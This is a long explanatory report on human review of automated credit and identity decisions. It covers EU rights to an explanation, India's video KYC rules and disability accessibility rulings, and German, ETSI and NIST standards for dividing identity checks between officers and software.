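A human reviewer looks at the case again. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't specify whether the reviewer must start from the original evidence or may simply check the software's work, and it sets no deadline. Feeding the same data into the same model will produce the same score, so the reviewer needs to look at the customer's credit report itself.

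The reviewer can approve the loan, offer a smaller one or refuse again. After a second refusal, Ruth can complain to the data protection authority or go to court, where she can claim compensation if the lender broke the GDPR and harmed her.

### What could change the result?

Ruth's case is the easiest kind because the data is wrong. Tom can remove the other woman's debts and recalculate the score. But the credit reference agency still holds the false record, so the next lender may refuse her too. She also needs to ask the agency for a correction, which the GDPR entitles her to do.

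Other applicants need new evidence. A man who started a better-paid job last month may look poor in three months of bank statements, and his new contract would show that he can afford the repayments. (A customer who fails a liveness check mainly needs someone to look at her, since more documents won't prove that she is present.)

Sometimes the data is right and the customer was refused because of the lender's own policy. Suppose the lender refuses anyone who has been in a job for less than six months, and a nurse has just moved from one hospital to another. No document will help her, because she did start recently. The reviewer can help only if the lender lets him make exceptions to the rule. Otherwise, he can explain the refusal but can't change it.

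The case is harder when Tom has the same accurate data as the model but thinks the score is too low. He should be free to disagree, but sympathy for the customer is not a sufficient reason.

### What the firm must explain

The customer in the Dun & Bradstreet case, known as CK, wanted a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The phone company turned her down because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a consumer credit agency, had automatically assessed her as too great a risk. The agency gave CK a score that suggested her credit was very good, and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally.

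An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not explained itself sufficiently. But Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough, so CK went to court again.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose the data it had used, its formula and the value it had given CK on each factor. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check its explanation.

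The Court of Justice, however, held that the agency must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that CK can understand which of her data it used. The court found neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step sufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that CK must be able to understand *how* the agency used her data. This matters to someone like Ruth, who could guess that a lender looked at her repayment history, but not that it was the reason for her refusal.

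Companies must explain even complicated models. The explanation must also describe what actually happened. This was CK's main difficulty, because her good score didn't fit the refusal. If the Vienna court confirms that the agency sent the phone company a different result, CK can obtain that result and an explanation of the difference.

The judges suggested that a firm could tell the customer how far different data would have changed the outcome. Such an explanation is easy to understand, but a firm can easily misuse it. Suppose Ruth would have got her loan either with €400 more monthly income or without the missed payments. The lender could truthfully tell her only about the income, and she would conclude that she earns too little. A good explanation would start with the data that counted most against her, which is also where an error would do the most harm.

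### When the firm claims a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet argued that a trade secret allowed it to say no more. Austrian law supported this argument because it generally denied people access to their data when that would reveal a business secret. The Court ruled that a country can't settle the question in advance. A firm that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see.

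This prevents the firm from deciding for itself what to keep secret. It also helps a customer who suspects that the explanation is false, because someone independent can compare it with the real calculation. But the procedure would be slow for an ordinary loan. The Court ruled more than five years after CK's first victory, in a dispute over a contract worth €120 a year.

Most applicants shouldn't need this procedure. Ruth doesn't need the formula to show that the debts aren't hers, and a lender can usually name the data that counted against her without revealing how much weight it gives each item.

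### Fines for poor answers

Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain its refusals adequately. According to the authority's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the company's software had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit. When the customers asked why, the company did not adequately meet its legal duties to inform them and give them access to their information.

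The authority did not name the company or publish its replies, so it isn't clear whether the customers received vague answers or none. The breach it described concerned how the company responded to customers, not its use of software or the refusals themselves. A company could therefore avoid this particular breach by explaining a refusal properly, without reversing it.

The fine made up nearly two-thirds of the roughly €775,000 in fines that the authority imposed in the first nine months of 2025. The company accepted the fine, which would have been higher if it hadn't cooperated and worked to improve how it handles such requests.

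Berlin's authority had dealt with a similar case two years earlier. BlnBDI's *Computer sagt Nein* (2023) announced a €300,000 fine on a bank that was not transparent enough about its automated refusal of a credit card application. Both cases suggest that a customer can ask the right question and still not get a proper answer until a regulator intervenes.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

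Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation when a firm makes a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that score credit. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The firm must explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken", according to RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*.

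The Article 86 right doesn't depend on software having decided alone, unlike the GDPR right that CK used. But as Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000* (2025) explains, it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. From 20 November 2026, the Consumer Credit Directive gives ordinary consumer borrowers a right to an explanation, once their country has written it into national law. After that, Article 86 may matter most for mortgages, which the directive excludes. If an officer refuses a mortgage after weighing a credit score, Article 86 could give the applicant an explanation that Article 22 wouldn't, but it wouldn't give her a new decision.

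On paper, the right in Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The amending law published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III to December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* shows, so it was not postponed.

It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until those rules apply. A borrower could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the act's list of high-risk uses, which names credit scoring.

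The lender has a better argument in the act's exemption for older systems, whose cutoff date moved with the delay. In the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the exemption covers the whole act apart from its prohibitions. Read literally, it exempts every credit model now in use from Article 86, unless the system's design later changes significantly. A recital extends the exemption to later copies of the same model, so a lender that buys one in 2029 might still owe its customers no explanation under Article 86.

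AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, published a contribution arguing that the right may have limited practical effect because the GDPR overshadows it. The exemption makes this seem more likely.

### How often do reviews succeed?

There seem to be no reliable public figures on how many refused applicants ask for a human review or how many then get a different result. The Hamburg case involved "several" customers, but the authority did not report how many others the software had refused or whether any of them eventually got a card. The Bank of England's surveys don't track customers' appeals.

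Figures from ombudsmen, who settle disputes between customers and firms, could fill part of the gap in evidence on refused loans and closed accounts. They would be much more useful if they separated decisions made by software from those made by staff. An ombudsman also usually sees only people who have already complained to the firm and remain dissatisfied. These people may have stronger cases than most or be more persistent, so their success rate with the ombudsman can't be used to estimate how often customers succeed in a lender's own reviews.

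A lender would need to publish how many people its software refused, how many asked for a review and how many results changed. It should also give the reason for each change, to help readers distinguish a data problem (50 corrected credit files, for example) from a badly written rule (50 exceptions for nurses). Later repayment records would show whether the reviewers were right to approve those loans.

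Those figures would still leave out the people who never asked for a review. The table uses invented numbers for a lender whose software refuses 10,000 applicants in a year.

| | Asked for a review | Didn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants refused | 200 | 9,800 |
| Refusals a careful reviewer would reverse | 60 | 490 |
| Time needed at 30 minutes each | 100 hours | 4,900 hours |

The lender could truthfully announce that 30% of its reviews succeed, though it would have corrected only 60 of its 550 mistaken refusals, or about one in nine. To learn about the others, it would have to review a random sample of unchallenged refusals. With these numbers, a sample of 400 would turn up about 20 mistakes.

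### Should customers have to ask?

The argument for review on request is that it focuses effort on disputed decisions. In the table, a reviewer finds six times as many mistakes per hour in the cases of people who asked for review as in those of people who didn't. Applicants often know things the software doesn't, so an objection is evidence that something may be wrong. It also gives Tom a specific question to answer. He is more likely to notice a wrong address in Ruth's file if she has told him to look for one than if he reads it as the fortieth routine file of the morning.

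The case against review on request is that the people who ask for it are not necessarily the people the software has wronged. An applicant has to know that software made the decision, that she may object and that there is something to object to. The Hamburg customers had good credit, so their refusals must have surprised them. Someone whose record shows two genuine missed payments and three that belong to a stranger would probably find her refusal believable. She has as good a reason to complain as Ruth, but she is much less likely to do so.

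Clearer letters would help, especially if they named the data behind the refusal and offered a review in the same paragraph. Some applicants still wouldn't ask for a review, either because they had borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate before the letter arrived or because they didn't want to argue with a bank.

Efficiency is a good reason to give disputed cases the most time, but it doesn't justify ignoring the rest. Once Tom has found the mix-up in Ruth's file, for example, the lender can search its other refusals for the same mismatch and reopen any that have it, without waiting for those customers to write.

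## How does a video KYC session work in India?

An Indian bank can open a full account over video for someone it has never met, but one of its own employees has to talk to that person live. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, calls this the Video-based Customer Identification Process, or V-CIP. Software checks the customer's face and location during the call, and the customer can't use the account until the bank has audited it. An Indian bank using V-CIP can't open an account by software alone, and it is unclear whether EU banks will be able to after July 2027.

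The rules for ordinary commercial banks are in the RBI's *Reserve Bank of India (Commercial Banks – Know Your Customer) Directions* (2025), which treat a V-CIP session as equal to a meeting in person. This matters because accounts opened by a quicker remote method, which uses a one-time password and the customer's Aadhaar (India's national identity number) without a video call, are tightly limited. The customer's deposits can't exceed ₹100,000 in total, and the bank must close the account after a year unless it has identified her more thoroughly, for example over video.

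### Consent, connection and location

Suppose Ruth lives in Pune and takes the call on her phone. The bank needs her informed consent, and its software must record it in a form that auditors can check and nobody can alter. The rules don't specify whether a person has to explain the process to her, so a short written explanation and a consent button may be enough.

Software also handles the connection. The call must originate from the bank's own secure network and be encrypted between Ruth's phone and the bank's system. The application must be able to block internet addresses that are outside India or disguised, and the recording must carry Ruth's GPS coordinates with the date and time. When the RBI introduced V-CIP in its *Amendment to Master Direction (MD) on KYC* (2020), it said the purpose of locating the customer was to ensure that she is physically in India.

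The two location checks can give different results. If Ruth's phone connects through her employer's network in Singapore, her internet address may place her abroad while GPS places her in Pune. The application should be able to block that call, and the rules don't expressly allow anyone at the bank to let it through. The rules don't cover the opposite case, an Indian internet address with GPS coordinates in Dubai, although an official who noticed it would have good reason to stop the call.

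The video must be good enough to identify Ruth "beyond doubt", which in practice the official has to judge. If the call drops, they must start a new session. A brief pause doesn't matter as long as it doesn't split the recording into several files. The RBI's *Amendment to the Master Direction (MD) on KYC* (2021) was stricter and required banks to abandon a session after any disruption. The relaxed rule should help customers with a weak signal, but someone whose connection fails every few minutes may never finish.

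### Live questions

An official named Vikram now questions Ruth. The order or type of questions has to vary between calls, so that a fraudster can't play a recording of someone answering them. In 2020 the RBI made the official responsible for varying the questions, but under the current text the bank is responsible. Software could therefore choose the questions, while Vikram asks them and judges the answers.

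Vikram must also watch for manipulation and suspicious conduct, and act on what he sees. If the bank observes anyone prompting Ruth, it must reject her application. A fraudster might be coaching a frightened victim, or coaching an impostor who doesn't know all of Ruth's details. Software that examines only the applicant's face could miss the prompting.

The bank must also confirm Ruth's financial circumstances with her "in a suitable manner". The rules allow Vikram to ask what she does for a living, or the application to show her the form she filled in so she can confirm it.

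### The identity document and the tax number

Ruth doesn't prove who she is by holding a passport up to the camera. The bank obtains her details electronically, in one of four ways:

- she confirms her Aadhaar record with a one-time password;
- she supplies an Aadhaar file or secure QR code that the bank can check offline;
- the bank downloads her record from India's central KYC registry, which stores the results of earlier checks;
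- she supplies an electronic identity document, for instance through DigiLocker, the government's online document store.

Software does most of this work, such as verifying the issuer's digital signature on an electronic document. A printout of that document isn't valid, presumably because the signature can't be verified on paper. An Aadhaar file or QR code can be at most three working days old. If Ruth can't complete everything in one sitting, the video call must happen within three working days of the bank getting her details.

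Ruth does hold up one card, which shows her tax number, called a Permanent Account Number (PAN), unless she has already provided an electronic version. The application captures an image of the card, and the bank checks the details against the issuing authority's database. Vikram must then make sure that the details in both records match what Ruth has told the bank. The rules don't say how much spelling may differ, so if one record includes her middle name and the other doesn't, he has to decide whether that is a mismatch.

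This arrangement makes some forgeries much less useful. A fraudster who pastes a new photograph into an Aadhaar file breaks its digital signature. He would do better to steal Ruth's real details and get control of her phone. The records would then all be genuine, and only the face on the screen would fail to match them.

### Liveness and face matching

Software and Vikram, the official, both examine Ruth's face. The application must include liveness detection and face matching "with high degree of accuracy", but the rules don't specify an error rate, so each bank chooses its own threshold. Vikram must also be able to check liveness himself, and he must make sure that Ruth matches the photographs in her identity and tax records.

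The bank "may use appropriate artificial intelligence (AI) technology" to make the process robust, but "ultimate responsibility" for identifying the customer stays with the bank. The bank therefore can't blame a software supplier for a false acceptance, but this responsibility doesn't establish whether Vikram or the software makes the final decision. That depends on the duties the rules give to each.

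| Software's result | Official's judgment | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The session continues |
| Pass | Fail | Vikram can't approve, because he has to ensure that the face matches and act on signs of fraud |
| Fail | Pass | The rules are silent; the bank may continue at its own risk |
| Fail | Fail | The bank rejects the application, and the officer records why |

The checks in the third row are difficult because the application has to contain them, but nothing in the V-CIP rules makes a failed check binding. A bank could therefore let Vikram override a failure. This would help a customer who failed because their photograph was ten years old, but also a fraudster who is good at talking to officials. A cautious bank might send such cases to a second official who hasn't spoken to the customer.

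The check in the second row protects the bank only if Vikram forms his own view. The rules don't specify whether he sees the software's score before or after he compares the faces. Having him record his judgment first would take a few seconds and reduce the risk of automation bias.

### From the call to a working account

At some stage the bank must also consider whether Ruth is an existing customer, whether it has rejected her before and whether her name is on a negative list. Software can search for all of this quickly, but the rules only require the bank to consider the results, so it doesn't have to refuse everyone the search finds. For example, an earlier session may have failed because Ruth's brother was telling her the answers.

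If Vikram rejects Ruth's application, he must record the reasons, but the rule doesn't require him to give them to her, so she may not learn what to correct. The bank also may not reject an application "without application of mind", an Indian legal phrase meaning that the decision-maker must have actually considered the case. Software therefore shouldn't issue a rejection that no official has thought about.

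If the bank suspects money laundering and reasonably believes that continuing the checks would alert the customer, Vikram must stop and the bank must file a report with India's financial intelligence unit.

The bank keeps the audio and video recording, a photograph of Ruth and a log showing which official conducted the session. It must store these in India. An outside technology supplier may help run the call but can't keep any of the data afterwards.

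Ruth still can't use her account, because every account opened through V-CIP must first go through a concurrent audit, which the bank carries out alongside its daily business instead of months later. The 2020 version of the rules required this audit to ensure the integrity of the process, and in 2021 the RBI added the acceptability of the outcome. An auditor could meet the original requirement by confirming that Vikram asked varied questions and that the PAN check succeeded. To judge the outcome, the auditor probably needs to compare the woman in the video with the one in the photograph.

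The V-CIP rules let the bank decide much of how this audit works. They don't specify who the auditor is, whether that person must watch the whole recording, how much of the work software can do, or what happens if the auditor disagrees with Vikram. A bank should treat the auditor's objection as a refusal until someone has resolved it. Under a very literal reading of the rules, the bank could activate the account after a bad audit, as long as the audit came first, but that would defeat the purpose of the audit.

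The audit can catch only false acceptances. If Vikram wrongly rejects Ruth, there is no account to audit, and his recorded reason may be the only trace of the mistake.

This process requires more staff time per account than even the strictest reading of the EU's Article 76(5). The bank described earlier, which opens 2,000 accounts a day, would need about 18 people to spend four minutes reviewing each one. If those four minutes were the audit and each video call took another five, the bank would need about 22 more people, or 40 in all, even if none of them waited for customers to connect. These times are invented for illustration.

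### Who can be the official?

Vikram has to work for the bank, because the rules allow only bank officials "specially trained for this purpose" to operate V-CIP. A supplier can provide the software, but its call centre staff can't run the session. The rules also forbid banks to outsource the decision on whether a customer has met KYC requirements.

A business correspondent may sit beside Ruth and help at the customer's end of the call. Business correspondents are agents who offer banking services on a bank's behalf, often in places without a branch. The correspondent might hold the phone or explain what a PAN card is. The bank must keep the correspondent's details and remains responsible for the identification.

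The RBI requires training that enables Vikram to check liveness, detect manipulation and act on it, but it doesn't specify the length or syllabus, or require a test. A lenient inspector could accept an afternoon of slides as enough. The bank would get much better evidence of his skill by planting a few false identities among his real calls, as the Dutch data protection authority suggests for other reviewers.

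If the bank detects a forged identity in a session, it must report the forgery to the authorities as a cyber event. It must also regularly update its software and procedures based on the forgeries it has detected, failed attempts and near misses.

The recordings these duties produce would show how long sessions take, the officers' notes would show why customers fail, and the reports would show which forgeries banks notice. But the V-CIP rules don't require banks to publish any of these records. Even if banks did, counts of detected forgeries would be as hard to interpret as override rates.

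### How the rules have changed

The RBI introduced V-CIP on 9 January 2020 as an optional method that required the customer's consent. Banks could identify customers with a one-time password or an offline Aadhaar check, but other financial firms could use only the offline check. The RBI "encouraged" firms to use AI and face matching, and from the start it required trained officials, varied questions and the concurrent audit.

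The amendment of 10 May 2021 made mandatory much of what the RBI had previously only encouraged. Liveness detection and face matching became required parts of the application, although AI in general stayed optional. The RBI also added the rule on prompting, detailed security tests and a duty to report forged identities. It still requires an official, so the additional software has not allowed banks to use fewer people.

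Banks can also use V-CIP for existing customers, whose details they must update periodically. The RBI's June circular *Updation/ Periodic Updation of KYC* (2025) noted a large backlog of these updates and listed V-CIP among the permitted methods. The campaign to clear the backlog was still going in November 2026, when *RBI Re-KYC Alert For Bank Customers* (Yadav, 2026) reported special camps running until the end of the year.

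Until late 2025, one set of KYC rules covered everyone the RBI regulates. On 28 November 2025, it issued separate directions for each type of institution. SCC Online's *RBI's Comprehensive Framework of 244 Directions* (2025) describes the much larger reorganisation they were part of. A co-operative bank now has to consult its own directions rather than those for commercial banks, and the RBI has to repeat some rules to keep the sets consistent. A month later, its *Reserve Bank of India (Commercial Banks – Know Your Customer) Amendment Directions* (2025) clarified who is responsible for records that firms upload to or download from the central KYC registry. This could matter in a video session, since a mistake in a downloaded record would carry over when Ruth moved to another bank.

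The main KYC amendments of 2026 did not change V-CIP. The RBI issued them on 18 September in six parallel sets for different types of bank, according to King, Stubb & Kasiva's *Corporate & Commercial Updates* (2026). The same law firm's *Banking & Finance Updates October 2026* (2026) explains that the amendment for commercial banks lets foreign portfolio investors have documents certified abroad, as non-resident Indians already could.

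The RBI's *Reserve Bank of India (Local Area Banks – Know Your Customer) Directions* (2025), which apply to a class of small regional banks, also have an update dated 1 October 2026. Jain (2026) reported in *RBI directs bank boards to sharpen strategic focus, effective Oct 2026* that new rules on which matters bank boards must decide took effect the same day. KYC policies need a board's approval, so the update may reflect those rules and have nothing to do with video.

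### Customers who can't blink

In July 2023 Pragya Prasun, an acid attack survivor, went to an ICICI Bank branch to open an account. According to NDTV's *She Could Not Blink For Bank KYC*, staff insisted that she blink for the camera, which her injuries made impossible. They insisted even though they could presumably see that she was alive and in the room. She was going through digital KYC, in which an officer photographs the customer in person, rather than V-CIP.

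Prasun and other survivors took their case to India's Supreme Court, which heard it together with a petition from Amar Jain, who is blind. The RBI replied that its rules had never required blinking and that an official could establish liveness in a video session by asking varied questions. If so, the obstacle was how banks had built their software and trained their staff. The RBI describes the text of its rules accurately, but allowing other tests does little to help a customer whose bank offers only one.

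The Court decided for the petitioners on 30 April 2025. Justice Mahadevan (2025), in *Pragya Prasun & Ors. versus Union of India & Ors*, reasoned that people now reach so many essential services online that access to them is part of the constitutional right to life. The judgment's 20 directions include requiring regulators to have firms accept alternatives to blinking, take thumbprints in place of signatures, involve blind people in testing new applications and train officials in disability awareness.

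One direction requires the authorities to set up human review of rejections where an accessibility problem prevented the customer from passing. A designated officer can "override automated rejections" case by case. For those customers, this settles the case in the third row of the table above. If the software fails Prasun and the officer is satisfied that she is who she claims to be, the officer can approve her.

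On 14 August 2025 the RBI responded with a short circular, *Compliance with Hon'ble Supreme Court Order dated April 30, 2025* (2025), telling regulated firms to comply with the judgment "as applicable". The same day, it amended the KYC rules so that a liveness check "shall not result in exclusion of person with special needs". Saraf and Partners' *RBI notifies amendments to Reserve Bank of India (Know Your Customer (KYC))* explains that this amendment also introduced the requirements to apply one's mind before rejecting an application and to record the reasons. The current directions add that customers don't have to blink, smile or frown.

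The amendment covers more people than the Court's direction on human review, but requires less. An officer must apply his mind before rejecting any applicant, not only one with a disability. However, that officer can be the one who conducted the call, whereas the Court wanted someone to look at the rejection again. The V-CIP rules don't assign a second officer to do this, so a bank has to find that duty in the judgment, which reaches it through a one-paragraph circular.

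Some people without a recognised disability have similar problems. *Access Denied?* (Simte, 2025) describes manual labourers whose worn fingerprints no longer scan and older people whose irises have changed with age. The judgment doesn't deal with these groups directly. A video session might help, since it can identify a customer without a fingerprint or iris scan, but only if she has a suitable phone and a steady connection, or a business correspondent nearby who has both.

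The rule on prompting remains a problem for blind customers. Jain had asked the Court to make the RBI find an alternative to automatic rejection, because he may need a sighted person's help during a call. None of the 20 directions covers prompting, and the current rules still require the bank to reject the application if it observes any. If a blind woman's daughter tells her to hold the phone a little higher, on a literal reading Vikram has to end the application, although the same rules forbid a liveness check that excludes her. The daughter also lacks the clear permission that a business correspondent has to guide the phone. It would be sensible to distinguish help with the camera from help with the answers, but the RBI hasn't written that distinction into the rule.

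## How do other countries divide identity checks between people and software?

A bank that checks identity by video can have a trained operator question the customer live, as India requires. It can also have the customer film herself and her passport in an app, and have a person check the recording later. Or it can let software decide and refer only the doubtful cases to a person. German banks that identify customers by video must use a live operator. A European technical standard and a US guideline also allow checks without one, on different conditions.

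### A live call in Germany

Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, sets out the country's rules in *Circular 3/2017 (GW)* (2017). As with India's V-CIP, the bank may treat the video call as an in-person meeting. The German finance ministry reasons that the customer and the employee are "face to face" through the video link and can see and hear each other.

Suppose Ruth, now in Cologne, takes the call from an employee named Jana. Jana must work in separate premises with restricted access. The bank must assign calls unpredictably, which makes it harder for a fraudster to reach an employee he has bribed.

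Jana records Ruth's consent and takes screenshots of her face and both sides of her identity card. Ruth tilts the card while Jana checks at least three security features, chosen at random from different categories. These might be a hologram, colour-changing ink and microscopic lettering. The system then picks a spot on the card for Ruth to cover with a finger, and Ruth passes a hand across her face. Jana enlarges stills of these movements and examines the edges of the finger and hand, where a false image laid over the video may break up. Finally, Ruth enters a one-time number that Jana has sent her by text or email.

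Software assists by calculating the check digits in the card's machine-readable lines and comparing those lines with the printed details. It can also compare the security features with reference images, though Jana may do this from stills instead.

Unlike India's central bank, BaFin doesn't require face-matching software. Jana has to be satisfied that Ruth is the woman in the photograph. She also has to establish that Ruth wants the account herself, which a face match can't show. A fraudster may have talked a victim into opening an account for him, so the bank must train its employees to determine "beyond doubt" that customers are acting of their own volition. That is hard to judge in a short conversation with a stranger, and the circular gives no measure of how often employees get it right.

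In Germany, Jana must end the session if the light or sound is too poor, or if there is "any other discrepancy or uncertainty". Ruth can then identify herself by another method that the law permits. If the bank has added its own face-matching software, Jana can still stop a customer whom the software would pass. But if it fails Ruth when Jana is sure that it is her, Jana probably can't overrule it, because the failed match is presumably a discrepancy. India's rules don't settle that case.

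Germany is less strict than India about who employs the operator. A bank can outsource the calls to another company, as long as that company doesn't subcontract them. Operators need training before they start and at least once a year, with extra sessions if, for example, fraud attempts increase significantly. The bank or its contractor must keep a complete recording, with sound, for five years.

### Will Germany allow software to decide?

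In April 2024 the finance ministry published a draft ordinance to replace the circular. *VideoIdent for All*, a note by the law firm Bird & Bird, explains that the draft is largely based on the circular and keeps the trained staff and the live procedure. But the draft also has sections on partly and fully automated identification.

The ordinance was still a draft in July 2026, according to an interest group's entry in the German parliament's Lobbyregister, where such groups declare what they are lobbying for. The group objects that the two sections on automation leave too many questions open and that the draft would exclude some EU identity documents. It wants the ministry to keep the circular's requirements for documents.

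In *Vorschläge zur Einführung einer Rechtsverordnung zur Videoidentifizierung (GwVideoIdentV-E)* (2024), the German banking association Bundesverband deutscher Banken asks the government to keep the existing video identification procedure, which it considers proven.

The ministry has little time left before the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation applies in July 2027. Any German ordinance would then have to be compatible with EU rules meant to make identification work the same way in every member state.

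### Manual, hybrid and automated checks

The European standard is *Policy and security requirements for trust service components providing identity proofing* (TS 119 461, 2025), which the standards body ETSI wrote for companies that provide trust services, such as issuing certificates for electronic signatures. It does not cover banks, but they face the same choice about which tasks to give to people.

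The standard separates the task of establishing that the identity document is genuine from the later task of establishing that the applicant is its rightful holder. A person does both in a manual check, and software does both in an automated one. In a hybrid check, software has to examine the document, and a person compares the faces, with or without help from face-matching software. If a physical document is held up to a camera, a person has to examine it too.

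An officer can be involved in a check without being on the call. In an "unattended" session, Ruth follows instructions in an app, and an officer may look at the recording an hour later. She has to film herself and her document at the time of the check, so an old video or a still photograph of the document isn't enough. The company also has to guard against injection, in which a fraudster feeds a false video stream into the system without showing anything to the camera.

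The standard has two levels of confidence, Baseline ("substantial") and Extended ("high"). The table gives the highest level that each kind of remote check can reach.

| | Person only | Software and a person | Software only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live call | Baseline | Extended | Not covered |
| Recorded session | Baseline | Extended, if software helps to compare the faces | Extended, if the document is digital |

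A check by a person alone therefore ranks below a check by software alone, the reverse of what German banking rules might suggest. But the automated check is easier, because it requires a digital identity document, such as the data on a passport's chip, that the issuing authority has digitally signed. Software can verify the signature mathematically, whereas an officer must judge whether the hologram on a plastic card looks right. A customer whose identity card has no chip can't use the fully automated route.

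The middle column also shows that an officer comparing the faces without software can reach Extended on a live call but only Baseline from a recording. Presumably this is because the officer on a call can react, for instance by asking Ruth to turn her head again.

### When the officer and the software disagree

In a hybrid check, the officer and the software can compare the faces in parallel, and the company must abort the check if their results differ. Alternatively, the software can compare the faces first, and an officer takes over if it finds no reliable match.

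The choice can determine whether Ruth passes. Suppose the software can't match her to a ten-year-old photograph, but the officer can. She would fail a parallel check but pass a check with fallback on the same evidence.

The invented figures below show how the choice affects both kinds of error for 1,000 impostors and 1,000 genuine customers. The software wrongly accepts 20 impostors and rejects 40 genuine customers. The officer, working alone, wrongly accepts 100 impostors and rejects 50 genuine customers. The officer's mistakes are unrelated to the software's.

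| Who compares the faces | Impostors accepted | Genuine customers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 20 | 40 |
| Officer alone | 100 | 50 |
| Both in parallel, and both must accept | 2 | 88 |
| Software first, officer takes every failure | 118 | 2 |

With fallback, an officer checks only the people the software rejects, and more impostors get in than if either had worked alone. Of 1,000 impostors, 20 fool the software and never meet the officer. The other 980 go to the officer, who accepts 98 of them, so 118 get in. Adding a human in this way makes the process easier on customers but lets more fraud through.

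Having the software reject clear mismatches and refer only uncertain cases can avoid most of the damage, but the ETSI standard doesn't clearly require this. For faces, it allows fallback wherever the software "does not yield a reliable match", which covers clear mismatches as well as borderline scores. For documents, it gives the narrower example of an officer stepping in when the automated result is uncertain.

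The parallel check would also work less well in practice than it appears to in the table, because people and software can make the same mistake. ETSI gives the example of a morphed photograph, which merges the faces of two people. Some countries let passport applicants supply their own photograph, so a genuine passport may contain a morph. An officer and a face-matching program may then both accept either person, so comparing their answers won't reveal the problem.

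### Software gets tests, officers get training

ETSI doesn't set a maximum error rate for face matching. Each company sets its own targets for false acceptance and false rejection, which must be at least as good as industry best practice, and tests its software against them. The software *must* meet the false acceptance target but only *should* meet the false rejection target, and the same is true for liveness checks. A company can therefore comply even if it rejects more genuine customers than its own target allows.

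An accredited laboratory must test the defences against false faces and injected video before the end of 2026, and again at least every two years. These requirements are much firmer than India's.

An officer who compares faces needs yearly training, a defined list of facial features to check, enough time, and working conditions that don't impede judgement. These requirements are sensible, and they would rule out a reviewer who had ten seconds per face. But the clause on manual comparison doesn't require a false acceptance rate, so a company can assume that a trained officer is good enough, even though it must measure its software's mistakes. It may also test the officer with the same set of faces.

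From 19 August 2027, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) makes this standard the reference for identity checks behind "qualified" certificates, the most trusted kind in EU law. It also requires that, when software decides alone, the company's targets for false acceptance and false rejection be no higher than its targets for hybrid checks.

This is a good principle because it stops a company from removing the officer and accepting more mistakes. But the comparison applies only if the company has hybrid targets, so one that has never used officers has no targets to match. The company also sets both sets of targets, so lenient targets for its hybrid process make the automated one easier to justify.

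Article 76(5) of the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation may require an EU bank to involve a person in opening Ruth's account, however accurate the software is.

### The American categories

The US equivalent is the *Digital Identity Guidelines* from NIST, the federal standards agency. Volume SP 800-63A-4 (July 2025) sorts identity checks by where they happen and whether an agent of the company takes part.

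| | With an agent | Without an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | Secure video session | Fully automated |
| On site | Agent present, or on screen at a kiosk | Fully automated kiosk |

A recording that an officer checks the next day doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Nobody talks to Ruth, so it isn't a video session with an agent, and because an officer reviews it, it isn't "completely automated" either. The European standard covers this case because it classifies checks by who performs each task.

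NIST defines three levels of identity assurance. A company can meet the lower two remotely or on site, with or without an agent. For the highest, a trained agent must deal directly with the applicant on site, and the company must collect a biometric, such as a facial image. The agent may appear on a screen if the company controls the place and the equipment, so a video call can reach the highest level from a company's booth but not from the applicant's own phone. Germany and India treat a video call on the applicant's phone as a meeting in person.

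The difference is probably due to who controls the camera, since it is far harder to inject a false video stream into a sealed kiosk than into a phone the fraudster owns.

### People who can't pass the standard check

The American guideline gives unusual cases to a "trusted referee", who has more training than an ordinary agent. A referee can make a risk-based decision about someone who lacks the usual documents or whose documents show a former name.

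NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, the chapter on general duties, also recommends that a company offer a referee to applicants who fail a fraud check in an automated session. If it does, it must give the referee a summary of what went wrong. For example, if the software stopped Ruth because her phone number had recently moved to a new device, the referee can ask whether she has just bought a phone. Without the summary, the referee would have to start again or guess.

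The chapter only recommends a referee for failed fraud checks, but it requires companies to offer redress. The complaints procedure must be easy to find and use, and companies must assess whether it resolves applicants' problems. Companies must also have controls to prevent their staff from colluding with fraudsters, which is a risk whenever a person can approve applicants.

NIST also recognises two kinds of helper for applicants. An "applicant reference" can vouch for the applicant's identity or circumstances, for instance if she is homeless. A "process assistant" can translate or provide accessibility support, but takes no part in the decision. India's rule on prompting lacks a distinction of this kind.

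The EU has a similar problem with missing documents. AMLA (2026) recognised in its February consultation draft of customer due diligence standards that asylum seekers, homeless people and others may have good reasons for not having a passport or identity card. A bank would still need all the usual information about them, but could get it by other credible means, such as a birth certificate for a small child whose parent opens the account. Deciding what is credible is hard to leave to software built to read passports.

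Even an ordinary identity document may not be enough, because the draft would require banks to find out a customer's nationality and place of birth, which some documents omit. Software that reads the chip correctly would still have to get the missing detail from another source.

### Can an electronic identity replace the video check?

If Ruth already has an official electronic identity, she may not need to show her face. Under the European standard, a successful login confirms her details and establishes that they belong to her, without an operator or a face-matching program. Those details can come from a European Digital Identity Wallet, an app for storing and presenting official identity information.

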